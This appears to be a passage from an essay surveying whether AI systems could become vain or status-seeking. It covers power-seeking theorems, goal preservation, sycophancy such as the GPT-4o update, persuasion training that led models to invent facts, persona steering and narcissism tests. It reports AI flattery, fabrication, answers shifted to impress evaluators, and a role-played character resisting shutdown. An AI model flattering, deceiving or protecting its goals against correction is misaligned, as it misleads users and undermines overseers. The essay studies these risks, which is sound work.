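Removing the audience identifies a third kind of agent, which likes elegant layouts and would carry on when nobody could see them, but it doesn't separate the other two. Removing the payoff is the cleanest test for vanity. In the last month, the most an agent will sacrifice is exactly w, so an experimenter could gradually raise the sacrifice required and note where the agent stops.

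The tests can go wrong in several ways. An agent may not believe that the service is closing. If it thinks there is an even chance of another month, the expected gain is half of 5, or 2.5, and even an agent with w = 0 will pay 2. An agent may also continue for a while out of habit from training. An experimenter could check for this by repeating the last month many times, so that the agent can learn that nothing follows. An agent that wants above all to be admired for its modesty might also stop as soon as it notices that it is being tested for vanity.

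### A theorem about power

Several researchers have tried to state the argument for instrumental convergence mathematically. In one of the earliest attempts, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) modelled a universe divided into regions, and proved that an agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about if it can gain more by using them elsewhere. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a result about power itself in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). Their model has a finite number of states, each with a reward. In each state, the agent chooses from a finite number of actions, which move it to another state, possibly with some randomness. The agent is optimal, meaning that no other way of acting would get it more reward.

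They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from that state on, averaged over many rewards it might have. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average, so it has more power.

A counting argument connects power with behaviour. Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and cares only about its long-run average reward. We can assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only six of them, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the other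 choice's options, then at least as many shufflings of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. They mean this when they write that "most" reward functions favour power.

The proof covers optimal agents in finite worlds, and no complex trained system is optimal. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold for trained systems too, but they leave testing this to future work. They also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

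The theorem does not cover esteem. Power in the model means having options, and nothing in the model represents other people's respect or deference. We might extend the argument to reputation. If a translator with a good name can choose from four jobs and an unknown one must take the only job on offer, then a good name leads to more options, and a similar count would favour getting one. But reputation can also remove options. A famous detective, for example, may be unable to follow somebody without being recognised. Even where the extension works, it would only make esteem a useful means. An agent with w above zero has a particular kind of reward, and the theorem does not show how likely that kind is.

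### Objections to instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue it, which Bostrom conflates. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time he would rather spend on other things and would probably fail. A reputation also takes time to build. Most dentists would get more patients if they were famous, but very few try to become famous.

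Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. He proves that, for any two options in a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either one. But he also finds three biases. With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An option with many possible results is rarely the best because it mixes good results with bad ones, while one with a certain result may be exactly what she wants. This bias can be small. In one of his examples with three options, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%. She also tends to keep her present desires, at least in many simple cases, and to favour choices that lead to more choices later.

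He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. A preference for having more choices may even make survival less likely. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same decision again if she survives. Playing leads to more of the possible futures, so randomly picked desires will usually favour it.

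Gallow doesn't discuss reputation, but his results suggest that the case for seeking it is no stronger than the case for seeking resources. Reputation often leads to more choices, which counts slightly in favour of seeking it, but it also depends on other people's opinions, which are hard to predict, and that counts slightly against it. Gallow also says that having more options than others can cause resentment.

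Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence could get resources and technology so easily that it would bother to get them. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that getting them has few drawbacks for Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence, is already assuming something about her desires. This is a good answer about Sia, but it's less convincing about a machine whose goals we partly know.

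In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also distinguishes between what is useful and what is worth pursuing, and asks how far an agent would go in pursuing it. He would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors. An agent might work to impress its clients and still refuse to lie to them.

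Thorstad's most original objection is to how the theorem counts states. Thorstad imagines engineers replacing the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either agents would go, which gives engineers an easy way to make them harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and treat them as one. But if agents judge states by what they are like, we can't predict much by counting states.

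He also objects that the theorem leaves out the people who choose the rewards. A man who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would make helping her the wrong choice, but nobody would conclude from this that he is likely to harm her.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but suggest that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. In a later paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli conjecture that different training rewards would give an AI different internal goals, and that most of these would lead it to seek power. Thorstad replies that the conjecture goes well beyond anything they have proved and needs its own argument. He seems to be right, although the conjecture could still be true.

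These objections weaken the narrower claim about reputation much less. The argument about the translating agent requires only that clients control the jobs, that good impressions bring more of them, and that the gain is worth the effort. All three are often true of commercial AIs. The agent's desires aren't randomly chosen, and the argument doesn't require almost every possible mind to want to impress clients. Instrumental convergence is therefore a rather weak reason to expect every intelligent machine to seek status, but it's reasonable to expect status-seeking from a machine whose goals depend on people's approval.

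### Whether the means can become an end

An agent that seeks esteem as a means might come to want it for its own sake, in which case w in the formula rises above 0. The agent might make this change deliberately. Bostrom notes that an agent may have reason to change its own final goals if others can see them. For example, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it to honor a deal. Omohundro describes a similar case, credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent gives itself a taste for retribution and lets its rivals know. This is an exception to Yudkowsky's argument that a fast machine would have no use for an instinct to retaliate.

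The same reasoning could apply to vanity, though neither Bostrom nor Omohundro applies it there. Suppose a client offers the translating agent four extra jobs in the final month, but only if he can be sure of elegant layouts to the end. An agent with w = 0 can't convince him, because he knows it will stop producing them. If it could verifiably change itself to w = 3, it would gain 4 and lose 2, so it would come out ahead even by its old standard. But a final goal of keeping its promises would satisfy the client just as well and be useful in many more deals, so vanity would be an odd choice.

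Training could do the same thing without anyone choosing it. In an ordinary month, the agents with w = 0 and w = 3 do the same work and earn the same reward, so training that consists entirely of ordinary months can't favour one over the other. Which of them emerges would then depend on other things, such as which is easier for the training method to reach. If one month in ten were a last month, the agent with w = 3 would lose an average of 0.2 a month, and training would push slightly against vanity. This is an inference from the example, not an experimental result. It fits Thorstad's distinction between what training rewards and what a system ends up aiming at internally, which may differ.

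People go through changes like this, sometimes knowingly. Bostrom mentions adults who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, correctly expecting that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to keep their final goals implies that a sufficiently capable machine would prevent such a change. An agent with w = 0 would regard a future self that spent 2 on applause in the last month as wasting money, so it has a reason to keep w at 0. Gallow's results support this item on Bostrom's list best. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In any case, an agent can protect its goals only once it has them and can influence its own training. A network that acquired a taste for praise early in training would have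 had no earlier goal to defend, and might later protect that taste.

### Machines that need people less

A machine that seeks esteem only as a means should seek less of it as it depends less on others. In the example, suppose clients control only a fraction k of the five extra jobs, and the agent can get the rest by itself. The elegant layout is then worth 5k, so an agent with w = 0 stops making the effort once k falls below 0.4. An agent with w = 3 continues even when k is zero. Growing independence therefore distinguishes the two agents, as the test that removes the payoff does.

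Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring independence, though. A surgeon depends on more people than a hermit does, and a very capable AI might get work that requires more trust from people or other AIs. It would also depend on others for electricity and chips unless it controlled them itself, as in scenarios where machines compete for resources.

The decline in status-seeking is only partly reassuring, because a machine that no longer needs people's approval may be more dangerous than one that still wants it. An agent that has treated people well to protect its reputation loses that reason when their opinion stops mattering. Bostrom warns against relying on such reasons to keep a machine's conduct safe, because its behaviour could change as soon as its situation did. People it then treated badly might well call it arrogant, but if it had simply stopped needing their good opinion, it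 would be less vain than most of them.

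## How human vanity could pass into machines

A machine could acquire a desire for admiration from people, though speed and skill at planning don't create one. Engineers could copy a vain person's brain, train a network to imitate what vain people write, reward it for answers that please people, or make it compete with other machines for an audience. Copying a brain would transfer the desire more or less intact. The other methods could produce anything from a boastful tone to a lasting concern with being admired.

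### Copying a brain

The economist Robin Hanson describes a society of "ems" in *The Age of Em* (2016). An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of one person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run a program that reproduces how each cell responds to the others. If the model is accurate enough, the em behaves as the person would. As with the copied brains in Kurzweil's forecast, the em of a surgeon who craved her colleagues' praise would crave it too.

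Hanson expects faster ems to have higher status than slower ones, but ems would care about status only because their human originals did. He also expects employers to make most ems from a small number of very productive people. If those people are more competitive than average, as they might well be, most ems would be too.

A less accurate copy of a person's brain could lose that person's vanity. McCarthy argued that human emotions depend on chemicals in the brain, so a copy that reproduced every connection but left out the chemistry might have the person's memories but care very little about being admired. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so we don't know how much of the chemistry a copy would need to be vain.

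### Imitating what people write

A language model first learns to continue human writing, and a lot of human writing is self-important. To predict the next line of a boastful memoir, the model has to learn what boastful people take credit for and whom they belittle. It learns modesty the same way, from thank-you letters and book acknowledgements. It can therefore produce boastful or modest writing, depending largely on the text it has to continue.

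Suppose that one writer in ten is a boaster, and that boasters write a certain kind of sentence five times as often as other people do. After one such sentence, the probability that the writer is a boaster is

(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 36%

After two sentences, it is about 74% if we treat them as independent evidence. A network that predicts text well has to act roughly as if it did this calculation, so a little boasting in a conversation makes further boasting more likely.

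In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) similarly saw earlier text pull a model towards modest, ordinary behaviour. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on new characters, such as a sarcastic or poetic assistant. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, and the retrained model was then told "Tell me more". Models that had completed only the first part of the training returned to the usual voice more often than fully trained ones.

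Human writing also contains ideas about how computers behave. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the computer Deep Thought dismisses a rival machine as a mere abacus. A network that has to speak as a brilliant computer could draw on characters like this one. It would then seem conceited, as people expect such machines to be, but only because it was imitating what people had written.

The second stage of training makes some characters much more likely than others, but the results vary between companies. When Maiya and colleagues let the three models choose between traits before any retraining, Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, and Llama was more colloquial. In one version of the test, the trait Gemma chose most readily was "anxious". Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, also attribute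 such differences to the data and methods companies use in training. Imitation therefore makes vanity and nearly every other human trait available to a language model, and later training strongly influences which traits users see.

### Training on approval

People who score a model's answers can only judge how good the answers look to them. An answer that looks good is usually better than one that doesn't, but people also like answers that agree with them, and they often can't check the facts. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for the score. This can lead to sycophancy, where the model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

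The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

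OpenAI had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a passage that appears in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explains that its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. We can see how this might happen with some invented numbers. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users give the frank answer a thumbs-up 60% of the time and the flattering one 80%. If training adds the two signals and gives the thumbs a weight of λ, the totals are

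frank: 0.8 + 0.6λ

flattering: 0.5 + 0.8λ

The frank answer scores higher overall when λ is below 1.5. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores frankness higher by the same margin.

The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the problem worse. OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests had not revealed the problem. Some expert testers had been uneasy about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreeableness and launched the update because its other results were good.

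Fitz and colleagues tested five models for sycophancy. They asked multiple-choice questions, rejected the model's answer and recorded how often the model then changed it. GPT-4.1 changed its answer 9.5% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 40.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 62.5%, Llama 3 70B 79.2% and Llama 3 8B 91.7%. Some of the changes may have been real corrections, especially in the smallest model, which got many answers wrong at first. But the range is so wide that sycophancy can't be an unavoidable result of training a chatbot.

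Training can also make a model more sycophantic without using any approval scores. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 replies from real conversations and rewrote them to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. On questions about medicine, general facts, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were an average of 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. When users added a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'.

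Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth, rather than retraining in general, seems to have caused the errors. Similarly, people find it harder to tell a friend that his business plan is hopeless just after comforting him about his divorce.

### Flattering people and wanting their admiration

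Vain people want praise, but a person can flatter others without wanting any in return. A courtier, for example, can flatter a king for his salary and not care whether the king admires him. A sycophantic model needn't have even the courtier's motive, because training may have made flattering answers more likely without giving the model any aim beyond the answer itself.

This complicates the test for vanity that removes the payoff and checks whether the behaviour continues. After training, a thumbs-up doesn't normally change a chatbot's network during the conversation, so its flattery already brings it no reward. This doesn't prove that the chatbot is vain, because a habit from training would explain the flattery just as well. A better test would make the model choose between pleasing the user and being admired. For example, if a user mistakenly remembered the chatbot's best idea as his own,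 a flatterer would congratulate him, whereas a vain chatbot would have some reason to correct him.

Sycophantic models often do things that a vain person would find humiliating, such as apologising for a correct answer. Someone who wanted to be admired for his knowledge would have a reason to defend that answer. This doesn't prove that the models lack vanity, because some people are so eager for approval that they give up all their opinions, though even they hope for something in return.

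Ibrahim and colleagues also tested how the models responded when users expressed admiration for them or deferred to them. The warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher than the originals' on plain questions, 11.9 points higher when users said they were sad, and 5.23 points higher when users expressed admiration or deference. If warmth training had made the models more susceptible to compliments, we might have expected admiration to widen the gap. This is only slight evidence against that effect, since the experiment wasn't designed to detect vanity and the models had no way to seek more praise.

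A vain user is a good test of whether a model flatters, because the easiest way to please him is to agree with his high opinion of himself. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 192 messages in which users described narcissistic, manipulative or callous behaviour and asked for reassurance. The messages covered 64 situations at three levels of severity each, and the researchers sent them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next 80B.

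The models challenged or corrected the user in 90.36% of their replies and encouraged the behaviour in 3.78%. The rest were mostly mixed, with a few refusals. When the behaviour was narcissistic, 93.46% of replies were corrective. The models did worst when the behaviour was mildly bad. Qwen corrected the user in every one of the most serious cases but encouraged the user in 15 of the 64 mildest. In one of these, a user who reported his siblings' spending habits to their parents asked whether it was natural that the parents trusted him more. Qwen's reply called it "healthy and mature". Claude did not encourage the user in any of the 192 cases.

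GPT-4o sorted the replies and agreed with the majority of three human judges on 82.7% of a sample of 55. The Claude result also needs some caution because Henestrosa and colleagues used the same model to draft the messages, though they edited the messages by hand. The experiment measures how models respond to a user's vanity, and a model could be modest and still encourage it. The vanity that sycophancy produces may be mostly human. Henestrosa and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic AI inflated people's opinions of themselves.

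### Competing for an audience

Companies also train models to compete for customers, votes and clicks. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who compared two versions of each message and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the version most of the audience preferred.

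In another version of the training, the model also learned to predict what each audience member would think of the two messages. This gave it practice in the second ingredient of vanity, representing other people's opinions, although these opinions were about the messages and not about the model itself. The training didn't require the third ingredient, caring about those opinions for their own sake.

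The models became somewhat more persuasive. The largest gain was for Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of the time against those of the original model. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the models also became less honest, even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. In a pitch for a watch case, one made up the detail that the case was silicone, and in a post about a bombing, one raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou report.

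Some of the increases sound larger than they are because the starting rates were low. The paper reports that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, and misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%. The increases are still worrying, because a company that sends a million messages would send thousands more misleading ones.

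This behavior isn't vanity, because the models were promoting watch cases and politicians. El and Zou didn't measure whether the models promoted themselves. But a chatbot competing for its own users would win them with claims about itself. The same training would probably make it boast if customers chose the assistant that sounded most brilliant, or act modest if they preferred modesty, which could be just as insincere.

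### Changing a model's character

If greater intelligence brought a conceited character with it, we'd expect it to be hard to change one without changing the other. Several experiments have tried to change a model's character and then checked whether its abilities changed.

Fitz and colleagues used only instructions, putting a description such as "I'm extremely friendly, extremely extraverted, extremely talkative" before each task. The tasks were a personality questionnaire and a set of ordinary tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. The descriptions of high and low extraversion never mention narcissism, but they greatly changed the models' ratings of their own narcissism. The table gives the rating out of 5, followed by the MMLU score.

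| Model | Low extraversion | No description | High extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.44; 84.4% | 3.11; 84.6% | 5.00; 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.56; 88.7% | 3.11; 89.4% | 4.67; 88.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.44; 75.1% | 3.33; 77.8% | 5.00; 75.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.44; 57.4% | 3.00; 63.5% | 5.00; 59.7% |

GPT-4.1 went from almost the lowest possible narcissism rating to the highest, while its exam score changed by a tenth of a point. The smallest model's exam score fell by several points, but it fell more when the model played an introvert with a low narcissism rating than when it played an extravert with a high one. This suggests that a model can keep its knowledge while its apparent opinion of itself changes completely. The ratings are weak evidence about what a model would do to be admired, because they describe how a persona answers questions about itself.

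Other descriptions did lower the exam scores. When Fitz and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to be extremely lazy, careless and irresponsible, its score fell from 84.6% to 67.8%. A description of a disagreeable character, which included the word "self-important", lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 63.5% to 52.6% but GPT-4.1's only to 83.8%. The models can't have lost any knowledge, because a description doesn't change the network's stored numbers. GPT-4.1 presumably gave careless answers because it had been told to be careless.

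GPT-4.1 got the top narcissism rating with two of the persona descriptions that changed a single trait, one making it disagreeable and the other extraverted. When challenged, it changed its answer 1.6% of the time with the disagreeable persona and 17.7% with the extraverted one, compared with 9.5% normally. So a persona that claims to be extremely narcissistic may be either stubborn or eager to agree.

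Maiya and colleagues changed the networks themselves. For each of 11 characters, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. A larger model read the constitution and answered questions in character. The researchers then trained a smaller model to answer more like that and less as it had before. Next, the smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too. In one reflection, a Llama model with a relaxed character wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

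To measure the results, the researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which it had chosen. A second model then guessed the choice from the first model's reply to a user. After 25,000 such choices between about 150 traits, the researchers calculated a score for each trait, much as chess players get ratings from their games. Arrogance fell in the models they had trained to be loving or to care about the good of humanity, even though the constitutions focused on what the models should be like, not on what to avoid. It fell even though these models had spent much of their training writing about themselves, which gave them plenty of practice with the first ingredient of vanity.

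The MMLU scores of these two characters stayed within about three points of the originals, roughly the margin of error. Qwen's scores on other tests changed more, rising over 10 points on one and falling about 7 on another. The largest losses came from a character that Maiya and colleagues had designed to give bad advice, which lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4% to 53.9%. Its constitution included instructions to mislead people, so some of its wrong answers were probably what it was trained to give. In the warmth experiment, exam scores also did not fall much, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

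Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, changed character by a third method, which adjusts the network's internal activity while it runs. They compared its activity when it displayed a trait with its activity when it didn't, and took the difference as a direction, *v*. If *h* is the normal activity at some layer, they replace it with

*h* + α*v*

where α sets how strongly they push. As Maiya and colleagues report, scores on tests like MMLU tend to fall as the push gets stronger. That cost may come from the method more than from the trait, since a strong push in almost any direction would disturb a network.

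Traits can also change in groups. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure computer code. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Some narrow kind of training might make a model vain by accident in the same way. But side effects may also be welcome, since arrogance fell in the experiments on kindness without anyone specifically targeting it.

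### What developers ask for

AI companies publish documents that describe the character they want their models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to be sycophantic and to say when it's uncertain. The 2025 versions also forbid it to adopt extra goals, such as its own survival or accumulating resources, as ends in themselves. A wish to be admired would presumably break the same rule.

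In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for humility about the limits of what Claude can see and understand. It also wants Claude to have a sense of security that doesn't depend on approval or on never making mistakes. This is close to the opposite of vanity, and it allows for confidence. For example, Claude could keep telling an annoyed user that a proof is correct without caring whether the user is impressed.

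These documents are evidence of what the companies want, but training doesn't always achieve it. OpenAI had already warned against sycophancy in its February 2025 Model Spec, two months before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It had designed ChatGPT to be useful, supportive and respectful, but the supportiveness turned into flattery, and OpenAI later wrote that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects.

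The results of Henestrosa and colleagues are more hopeful, since GPT-5 and Claude rarely or never encouraged bad behaviour. But we can't tell how much of this is due to the documents, because the companies' models also differ from Llama and Qwen in size, data and training methods. We also can't tell whether the models meet the standard themselves, because the test covered only how they answer vain users. A better check would compare two copies of one model that differ only in the content of their constitutions, as Maiya and colleagues did on a small scale.

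### Whether a persona's vanity is only an act

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a part. In the game of Twenty Questions, one of their examples, a person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a language model may not settle on one. If you ask it to reveal the answer several times from the same point in the game, it can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, a model that boasts may have no settled opinion of itself, just as an actor can play Malvolio, the conceited steward in *Twelfth Night*, without being conceited. The model is continuing the speech of a boastful character, and it could have continued as a modest one.

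This is a good reason not to take a chatbot's boasts as a report of what it wants. But an actor playing Malvolio has no real servants to dismiss and stops playing him when the play ends, while a model with access to email and a bank account can act on its part in the real world. Shanahan and his co-authors make this point about survival: a chatbot that plays a character who fears death could do real harm to avoid being switched off, whether or not it fears anything. A model that plays a conceited executive could likewise ignore its colleagues' corrections and take credit for their work, which would harm them even if it was only playing a role.

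Personas affect more than tone. When Fitz and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a disagreeable, careless and anxious character, its score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 71.4% to 45.0%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only half a point. The model was answering test questions rather than making real decisions, but its answers changed as you would expect from such a character.

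How much a role matters depends on how stable it is. Maiya and colleagues tried to get their models to drop their characters, for example by telling them to ignore all role-play and answer as their real selves. Models that had only a written description of their character often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained models usually stayed in character. In the "Tell me more" test, a program that sorted replies by character scored 0.95 out of 1 for the fully trained Llama and Gemma models and 0.86 for Qwen. After only the first part of the training, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen.

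Maiya and colleagues compare this to the difference between how an actor behaves onstage and offstage. Shanahan could answer that the assistant is itself a role and that the training has only replaced one role with another. That may well be right, but it makes little difference here, where "character" means how a model is disposed to behave. If a model acts arrogantly in nearly every conversation and keeps doing so when people tell it to stop, users can expect arrogance from it, whether or not it is playing a role.

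Vanity is harder to establish, because it depends on what a system will give up for admiration. The closest of the 11 characters is perhaps an apologetic assistant that plays down its skills and constantly asks for reassurance. Although it sounds the least conceited, it may care the most about what people think of it. Maiya and colleagues tested how reliably their models keep to such a manner, but not whether the apologetic one would give a worse answer to get reassurance.

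## What language models report about themselves in personality tests

Psychologists usually measure narcissism by asking people to describe themselves, and for several years researchers have asked language models the same questions. The test is easy to run, but it is valid only if a model's answers describe the model.

### How a model takes a narcissism test

Many of these studies use the Short Dark Triad, or SD3. It has 27 statements, nine of them about narcissism, and people rate each from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). One of the nine is roughly "Groups tend to be boring without me." For three of them, such as one about being an ordinary person, agreement indicates less narcissism, so the scorer subtracts those ratings from 6. The narcissism score is the average of the nine ratings.

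Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, gave SD3 to five models. They presented one statement at a time and asked the model to pick one of the five options and explain its choice. Since a model may favour an option because of its position in the list, they used all 120 possible orders and collected three answers for each, or 360 per statement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tend to avoid stating preferences, so the researchers also told them that they were taking a test and had to answer.

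| Respondent | Average narcissism score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.02 |
| InstructGPT (GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions) | 3.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.34 |
| GPT-4 | 3.37 |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | 3.36 |
| People (7,863, from ten studies) | 2.97 |

All five models scored above the human average, but even InstructGPT was only half a point above it, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.61 in the human data. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) likewise found scores above the human average in all but one of its observations.

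Other early studies found that GPT-4 scored below the human average. *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) found much less narcissism than in typical people, although the score rose from 2.83 to 3.85 when the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, was raised from 0 to 1. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), GPT-4's average across the three SD3 traits was below the human average, whereas it was slightly above in Li and colleagues' results. These last two studies compared the models with the same 7,863 people, so the difference must come from the version of GPT-4 or from how the researchers asked the questions.

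### Newer models

More recent scores are less striking. For example, in the persona experiment by Fitz and colleagues, four models without a persona rated their own narcissism close to the human average.

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 questionnaires in Russian, including SD3, to 22 models, among them GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4. In the 9,642 entries they collected, the most pronounced tendencies were neuroticism and anxiety. Among the darker traits, they report hostility and suspicion in most models and Machiavellianism in Qwen3, but despite the title, they don't single out any model for narcissism.

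Fedorinina and colleagues decline to infer that the models have human-like traits. Their caution is reasonable because they told each model that it was a human filling in a questionnaire, so the answers may describe an imagined person. When they asked for explanations, many models described constructing someone emotionally balanced. This is hard to reconcile with the high neuroticism scores, and Fedorinina and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model actually chose. One model, o4-mini, wrote that it always answered "1" because it had no real self on which to base a preference and wasn't allowed to lie.

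One of the questionnaires includes a "lie scale", meant to catch people who make themselves look too good, for example by denying that they ever gossip. Eighteen of the 22 models had raised scores on it. These scores may just result from training on polite, well-behaved answers, though in a job applicant they would suggest an effort to make a good impression.

Fedorinina and colleagues also asked 15 people to take the tests and then give them to the chatbot they used most. On SD3, people's scores correlated with their chatbots' at .50. This doesn't show that vain users tend to have vain chatbots. Most people score lower on psychopathy than on narcissism, and so do most models, which would produce a positive correlation even if each person were paired with a stranger's chatbot.

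### Answers that change with what is at stake

Another kind of test asks a model to choose a response to a situation rather than describe itself. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduced one called TRAIT, which offers four responses to each situation, two typical of people high in a trait and two typical of people low in it. A question about narcissism might describe a colleague presenting a joint project and ask whether you would interrupt to mention your own part. TRAIT divides narcissism into grandiosity, entitlement, dominance and superiority. It has no separate facet for wanting admiration, so a high score would be better evidence of arrogance than of vanity.

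In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave TRAIT to seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5. Each model answered about 1,000 questions on narcissism several times, after different introductions. The score is the percentage of narcissistic choices.

| What the model read first | Narcissism score |
|---|---|
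| The answers are private and nobody will judge them | Fairly low |
| The answers help to decide who gets a job at a psychological treatment centre | Fell in most models |
| The answers help a court to decide on easier custody | Mostly smaller falls |
| The answers help to decide who gets a leadership job that involves harming employees | Rose in most models |
| The answers help to decide between punishment and treatment after a serious incident | Mixed |
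| The same leadership job, with an instruction to seem ruthless | Rose by over 70 percentage points in most models |
| The same incident, with an instruction to seem severely impaired | Smaller but substantial rises |

Scores can't exceed 100%, so any model that rose by more than 70 points started below 30%. The same model can therefore appear modest or extremely narcissistic depending on a few sentences of instructions. GPT-4.1 often gave no usable answer when instructed to seem bad, especially in the legal case, where up to 61% of its answers were missing. Its safety training may have prevented some of the answers that would have counted as worst.

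Random switches in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average, so Popa and colleagues counted how many answers moved each way. If 150 answers become less narcissistic and 50 become more so, the score on 1,000 questions falls by 10 points, and the imbalance is (50 − 150) / (50 + 150) = −0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. The shifts were most consistent for narcissism and Machiavellianism and least consistent for psychopathy.

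This looks a lot like impression management, an effort to control what others think of you. People who apply for a job as a carer also play down their selfishness without being told to. In the first five conditions, nobody told the models how to answer, yet most gave the answers that would probably get them the job.

But a model could do this without trying to impress anyone. A network that predicts text will make a ruthless answer more likely after a description of a ruthless job, just as it makes boasting more likely after a boast. The model may also have used the introduction as information about what character to play. Popa and colleagues therefore don't treat the shifts as intentional impression management. The added length of the introductions can't explain the results by itself, because the two job descriptions moved the scores in opposite directions.

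An experimenter could better tell the explanations apart by keeping the job description but also telling the model that a computer will delete its answers before anyone reads them. A model trying to impress the employer would have no reason to adjust its answers, while one only playing a suitable character would adjust them just as much as before.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

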